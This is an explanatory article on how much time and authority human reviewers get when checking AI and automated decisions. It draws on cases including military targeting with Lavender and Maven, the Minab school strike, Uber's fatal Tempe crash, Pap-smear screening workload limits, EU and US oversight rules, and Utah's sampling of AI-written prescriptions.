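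The army disputes this account, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement published by the Guardian, it denied using an AI system to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides may partly be describing different things, since officers with a long list of names may not carry out the independent examination that a written rule requires. Neither side has published logs of how long the reviews took.

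### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they did this with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform powered by the software company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Maven combines intelligence from many sources, can suggest and rank targets, and cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

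Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, which sounds almost as hurried as the Lavender reviews. But this would be the thinking time only if one person reviewed every target, one after another. If n reviewers work in parallel for H hours on N targets, and each target needs k separate checks, the average time available for a check is

$$t = \frac{nH}{kN}$$

For 1,000 targets, the possibilities include:

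| Reviewers at work at any time | Hours available | Checks per target | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 24 | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 24 | 4 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 48 | 1 | 58 minutes |

Keeping 20 reviewers at work around the clock takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts. The third row applies if, for example, an analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander must each review every target, and the 20 people are divided equally among the four jobs. The last row applies if reviews begin before the strikes do, which is realistic because Albergotti reports that people normally look over planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

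The formula gives the most time reviewers could have had per case on average, since it assumes they did nothing else. For Cigna, the spreadsheets listed the cases each doctor handled, so the formula was enough to rule out careful review. For the first day of the Iran war, the number of reviewers isn't public, so the strike count is consistent with anything from a glance to an hour's work per strike.

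The total reached 13,000 targets after a month, an average of about 430 a day, so the first day was more than twice as busy as the average. Twenty reviewers who needed an hour per target could handle 480 a day. They could keep up on an average day, but on the first day they could review less than half of the targets unless they had done much of the work in advance.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. This is an outside expert's judgement, not a measurement.

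### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its inquiry, but press reports citing US officials agree that American forces were involved and relied on outdated intelligence.

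The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the legal journal Just Security, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, repainted in bright colours and equipped with playgrounds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target.

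One explanation is human error that began long before the war. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say the base was probably on a list of targets people had compiled over decades. On this account, analysts missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to enter them in the database. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Others later reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry.

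A second explanation is overreliance on AI, which O'Connor lists among the causes given in media reports. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Both could be true, and the reviewer could still have relied too much on the AI by approving a bad recommendation. Accounts of the AI's role conflict. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

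The media reports that O'Connor summarises also mention ignored warnings. If the inquiry confirms that warnings were ignored, people had a reason to stop and look, but the inquiry would still have to establish whether they went ahead because they were in a hurry.

A reviewer who had only the old images and the old database entry could have studied them for half an hour and still seen a naval base. Comparing them with recent images or searching the internet might have revealed the school quickly, and Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included it. As with the silent faults in *Looks Fine to Me*, the hard part was thinking of the right check.

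The military had also cut its staff for preventing civilian deaths. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed to a Senate committee that the command's office for this work had gone from ten people to one, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut from 10 employees*. He added that the other nine were still working to reduce civilian casualties. ProPublica reports that Central Command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. None of these accounts shows that a team of ten would have examined this particular target, so the cut is at most a possible contributing cause.

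Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In a letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst raises a concern. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It had still not released the findings by 26 November.

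Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. So even if Maven did not cause the Minab error, it may have made people less likely to catch it, because a faster process gives them fewer chances to notice an old mistake before acting on it.

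### One operator instead of two in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

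The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised a pedestrian and failed to predict Herzberg's path. Uber had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second to prevent needless stops. The operator was looking down for most of the last few seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

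Uber had originally put two people in each test car, one to drive and one to record how the system behaved. A few months before the crash, it removed the second person and gave the recording work to the driver, with a new screen that was meant to make it easier. The NTSB found that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard against distraction. (The experiments on second reviewers suggest that such a safeguard works less well when the two people share responsibility.)

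The operator had only one car to supervise and no backlog, so a queue did not limit the time available. The difficulty was closer to the one Bainbridge described, of watching a system that rarely needs help. But fatigue from a long watch is not a sufficient explanation, because the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than the half hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail, and the NTSB found that a personal phone had distracted the operator throughout the trip.

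Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but the NTSB found that managers rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

Responsibility was disputed for years. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming at the time, but the operator's lawyers said it was only playing in the background while the operator looked at work messages on a company phone. If they were right, the operator was distracted by a second task for the employer, much like the participants in the flight simulator experiment who monitored automation alongside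 other tasks.

When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and began to monitor their attention in real time. Uber sold its self-driving programme in 2020, and Albergotti attributes the programme's end to this single crash.

### Why these cases are known

Each of these cases became public because someone died, a patient fought a bill or officers talked to a journalist. Other teams may spend 20 seconds on a decision, or have one person watch a car, without causing any harm that outsiders notice. Uber ran single-operator cars for months before the crash. These cases therefore can't show how much a shortage of time raises the risk.

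These cases are better evidence about causes, and lack of time was seldom the only one. Cigna's doctors worked too fast to read their files, but the company had also designed the process so that they wouldn't open them. Lavender's reviewers were checking the wrong thing, and those in Minab probably had outdated information. In Tempe, the operator had time to react but wasn't watching the road. Hiring more reviewers alone might not have helped much in any of the four cases.

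The organisations also had warning signs before outsiders found the problem. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how fast they cleared cases, the Israeli army had its sample of Lavender's errors, a US analyst had recorded the changes in Minab, and Uber had video of its operators. Such information protects people only if someone has the time to look at it and the authority to slow the work down.

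## Rules that set workload limits or require time for review

In the cases above, the organisations decided how much time their reviewers got. Rules can limit that choice. The most common rules impose a general duty to make human oversight effective. Some go further and require organisations to give reviewers the time to examine a case or the authority to overrule the system. Very few set a number, such as the most cases one person may review in a day. The best-documented numerical limit comes from cervical cancer screening in the United States.

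### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

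Neither article specifies how long a review should take or how many cases one person may handle. A regulator could argue that "support" includes time, or that nobody can interpret an output correctly in five seconds. But Article 14 binds the developer, who doesn't set users' caseloads, and Article 26 leaves users free to organise their own staff. Developers could partly address this by stating a review time in their instructions, which Article 26 requires users to follow.

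The Act does set one number, for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule does not set a minimum time for either check.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to the law firm VdA, the high-risk rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028.

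### When human involvement is only a formality

EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a decision still counts as solely automated if a human reviewer routinely applies the software's result without influencing it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

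In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The score may therefore still count as an automated decision when an employee formally decides on the loan but almost always follows the score.

The EDPS is more specific about time, although its advice isn't a legal interpretation. It wants organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time", and it counts stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours among the conditions for effective oversight. It also wants external auditors to check whether reviewers have enough time and information to intervene. It doesn't suggest a caseload or a minimum time.

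Two of its examples show why time alone may not be enough. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could override software that sorted jobseekers into three categories. The advisers had excessive workloads, but some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides, and more time per case would not have helped advisers who weren't allowed to disagree.

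Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets a similar standard in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers have to weigh up the system's recommendation and consider other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The British guidance puts more emphasis on proof than the EDPS does, but covers less about the working conditions that make a real assessment possible.

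It is difficult to prove how carefully someone checked a file, because neither a high approval rate nor a long review time shows this. Time logs can at least show which reviews were too short for anyone to have read the file.

### A limit of 100 slides a day

In a Pap test, a laboratory worker known as a screener checks cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. In 1988, after newspaper reports about laboratories that rushed this work, the US Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). Under the CLIA rules, a screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50.

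The limit of 100 came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A later government study timed 102 screeners, whose median time for a fully manual slide was about 4.8 minutes. This is weak support for the limit because the screeners were already working under it, and because the study measured how long they took rather than how long they needed to be accurate.

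The limit of 100 slides is only a ceiling. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains that a supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it every six months. Under the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), laboratories record each screener's slides and hours, including work for other employers, so that nobody can exceed the daily limit by working at more than one laboratory. A second person re-examines a tenth of the slides that a cytotechnologist called negative.

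Inspectors can check compliance with such rules from paperwork. One inspection report, the *Summary Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), faults a laboratory for failing to set and reassess individual workload limits, and for having no procedure to reduce them on shorter workdays.

The limit varies widely. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 32 slides in the United Kingdom, 25 to 50 in Italy, 70 in Australia and 80 in Canada. New York's limit has been 80, or up to 96 for screeners with a good record, but in August 2026 the state proposed raising it to the federal limit of 100.

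### Slides that a machine has already searched

Since 2003, US laboratories have been able to use machines that search a slide before the screener does. The ThinPrep Imaging System picks out 22 small areas, or fields, for the screener to check. If none looks abnormal, the screener can call the slide negative. Otherwise, the screener has to examine the whole slide.

Laboratories disagreed about how to count these slides, so in 2010 the FDA set a standard method. A slide on which the screener checks only the fields counts as half a slide, one that the screener examines in full without the machine counts as one, and one that gets both checks counts as one and a half. If m is the share of machine-searched slides that also need a full examination, the most a screener may handle in a day is

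$$N = \frac{100}{0.5+m}$$

This gives 200 slides if none needs a full examination, 143 if a fifth do and 100 if half do.

The weights count the extra work of a full examination toward the screener's limit. They also give a laboratory that wants to process as many slides as possible a reason to avoid full examinations, since each one uses as much of the limit as two slides on which the screener checks only the fields.

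The manufacturers' trials gave little support for such high workloads. In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, the pathologist Elsheikh (2012) points out that the company got the ThinPrep trial's highest average, 230 slides a day, by scaling up to eight hours the output of a screener who worked just over four hours a day. Elsheikh also calculated that at 200 slides a day, each slide gets 144 seconds, of which handling it and using the computer take 91. The remaining 53 seconds allow 2.4 seconds to look at each of the 22 fields.

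### The evidence for a lower limit

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) asked three screeners to speed up over eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to aim for about 15% above that faster pace. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

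| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Slides per day, by the FDA's method | 66 | 83 |
| Time per slide | 5.0 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Slides examined in full | 25% | 20% |

The second row, derived from the paper's other figures, shows that even the fastest pace was within the legal limit of 100.

Screeners called a smaller share of slides abnormal when they sped up, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. At their usual pace, they called 291 of 2,795 slides abnormal (10.4%). The paper reports 8.3% for the fastest pace, but the counts for the individual screeners add up to 267 of 3,107 (8.6%), and a combined table lists 300 abnormal slides, which would be 9.7%. The drop to 8.6% is statistically significant, but a drop to 9.7% could easily be due to chance.

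Another result also suggests that the screeners had become less willing to call a slide abnormal. Among the slides they called borderline, the share from women with a high-risk virus rose from 48% to 59%, as would happen if they were passing over milder cases. In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had ignored subtle signs that would usually have prompted a full examination. In signal detection terms, they had shifted their criterion, and they may also have become less sensitive.

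Elsheikh summarises a study that used the same design with a different machine and had similar results. Its three screeners went from 77 to 114 slides a day, or from about 67 to 79 by the FDA's method. The share of slides they found abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%.

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method. It also recommended limiting screening to seven hours a day, requiring breaks, and fully examining at least 15% of machine-searched slides. Other professional societies endorsed the advice. The limit of 70 fits the two studies well, since the usual pace in them was just below it and the fastest just above. But the studies covered only six people, and neither had a comparison group that kept to its usual pace, so we can't tell from them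 exactly where accuracy starts to fall.

Roberson (2012) pointed out in comments to a federal advisory committee that the limit of 100 dated from before automated screening. In another comment, *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) agreed that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but argued that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient".

### How AI systems inherited the limit

Newer systems replace the microscope with a screen. Hologic's Genius system photographs the whole slide, and an AI algorithm selects images of suspicious cells for the screener to review. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts each AI-assisted review as half a slide, which allows 200 a day, or 144 seconds each. A full examination under the microscope adds one slide to the count, as with the older machines. The instructions in Hologic's *Genius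 Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) have the laboratory's supervisor set each screener's limit.

In Hologic's trial, screeners and pathologists caught 81.5% of serious abnormalities with the AI and 74.0% with a microscope alone, although false alarms rose from 2.8% to 5.2%. The company also timed 12 screeners, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. The faster screeners were about as accurate as the slower ones, and the FDA concluded in its summary that the data didn't indicate an effect of review time on accuracy.

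This comparison can't show that hurrying is safe. Each screener chose their own pace, so the fast ones may simply have been skilled, and the slow ones might have missed more if made to work as fast. When Elsheikh and colleagues asked the same people to speed up, those people found fewer abnormal slides. The trial was also unlike ordinary screening because more than 30% of its slides were abnormal, compared with about 10% in Elsheikh's laboratory, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. The screeners weren't working on the trial full-time, so it doesn't show whether anyone could review 200 cases a day for weeks without missing more.

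### When a maximum becomes a target

The FDA warned laboratories in 2010 that the daily limit "should never be used as an expectation for daily productivity". Some laboratories were encouraging their screeners to meet "expectations" instead of quotas. Elsheikh (2015) explains that the authorities don't usually consider these expectations illegal, because laboratories set them for each person and don't require a minimum number of slides.

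A legal maximum can become a target because it looks like an official finding that the number is safe. A laboratory that pays screeners by the day also saves money with every extra slide they read up to the limit, and a manager can tell a screener who wants to stop at 70 that the law allows 100.

People may turn an expectation into a quota by themselves. Elsheikh and colleagues told their three screeners that they had no minimum to meet, but the screeners set one for themselves. Two of them used a timer to keep up. They stopped asking colleagues about difficult slides because it took too long, and they felt guilty for thinking more about their pace than the patients. They didn't believe they could work like this routinely.

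Personal limits could have the same problem. Gutierrez proposed having the machine calculate each screener's workload in slides, using weights based on that person's own recent speed. A screener who hurried for a few weeks would get lower weights and so be allowed more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would reduce this effect. Basing them on accuracy as well would address it more directly.

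### Laws on insurance denials

Several US states now require a clinician to make or review decisions to deny care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances. Texas bars automated systems from making these denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement, rather than rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

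These laws target bulk sign-offs like Cigna's, but none of the three sets a minimum review time. A doctor who opens each file for ten seconds has arguably reviewed it individually, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether that was enough. Regulators could find the worst cases by dividing the hours doctors spent on reviews by the number of denials they signed.

Since January 2026, federal rules have given private Medicare insurers a maximum of seven days to answer an ordinary request for advance approval and 72 hours for an urgent one. These deadlines protect patients from long waits. But an insurer with too few doctors can meet them by shortening its reviews, and the deadlines are much easier to enforce than the quality of the reviews.

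A minimum review time would also have drawbacks. A doctor may need one minute to review a claim for a test that the policy plainly excludes, but an hour for a disputed cancer treatment. If the law required five minutes for every claim, doctors would waste time on the simple ones, and insurers might treat five minutes as enough for the hard ones.

### What Utah's sampling can detect

In Utah's pilot of AI-written acne prescriptions, a physician reviews the decisions for all of the first 500 patients, the first 100 in advance, and then only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

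If the first 500 reviews found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That assumes the physician recognises every error, but a physician who has already seen the AI's choice may miss some.

The weekly sample is much weaker. If a share p of prescriptions are wrong, the physician recognises a share h of the wrong ones, and the sample contains n prescriptions, the chance of finding at least one error in a week is

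$$1-(1-hp)^n$$

Suppose a physician reviews a sample of 20 prescriptions each week, 1% of prescriptions are wrong, and the physician recognises every error. The chance of finding an error in a given week is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, so finding the first one would take five and a half weeks on average. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 55 patients would have received a wrong one by then. If the physician recognised only 70% of errors, the weekly chance would fall to 13%.

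If a faulty update made 10% of prescriptions wrong, the physician reviewing the same sample would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. But a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, such as prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to, would take about a year to appear in the sample, and the pilot's contract lasts twelve months.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a week when 1% of prescriptions are wrong, the physician would have to check 299 prescriptions, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes each. Sampling riskier cases would take less time, and the EDPS recommends checking more cases where the system has low confidence. Some cases should still be chosen at random, because the AI may also be wrong when its confidence is high.

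### Measurement, gaming and evidence

The rules differ in how easily someone can check compliance, how an organisation could comply without careful review, and whether anyone has shown that they improve decisions.

| Rule | Can outsiders measure compliance? | How could an organisation game it? | Evidence of better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on oversight | Only by investigating each case | Appoint a qualified reviewer and assign far too many cases | None yet for the AI Act, whose duties don't apply until 2027 |
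| State laws on insurance denials | Partly, from signatures and file logs | Open every file briefly | Too early to tell |
| US slide limit | Yes, from records of slides and hours | Treat the limit as a quota and discourage full examinations | Indirect, from two small studies of faster screening |
| Utah's stages | Yes, from the number of prescriptions reviewed | Approve quickly, or sample easy cases | None yet |

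The evidence for the slide limit is indirect. The studies suggest that working faster makes screeners miss more, but they don't compare laboratories with and without a limit, as researchers in Queensland did for nurse staffing ratios. They also found that detection dropped at workloads below 100 slides, which suggests that the federal limit is too high to prevent the drop.

One advantage of the slide rules over the others is that laboratories must also re-examine a share of the negative slides. A supervisor who finds too many misses can lower that screener's limit, even if the screener has never exceeded 100 slides. An organisation that reviews AI output could adopt the same arrangement with a different limit.

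A workload limit for human review of AI would also need to weight cases, as the FDA does. Loan files and code changes vary far more than Pap slides, so a simple limit on the number of cases would encourage reviewers to pick the short ones. Weights based on how long a careful review takes would reduce that incentive, but somebody would have to update them whenever the AI began producing longer or more complicated work.
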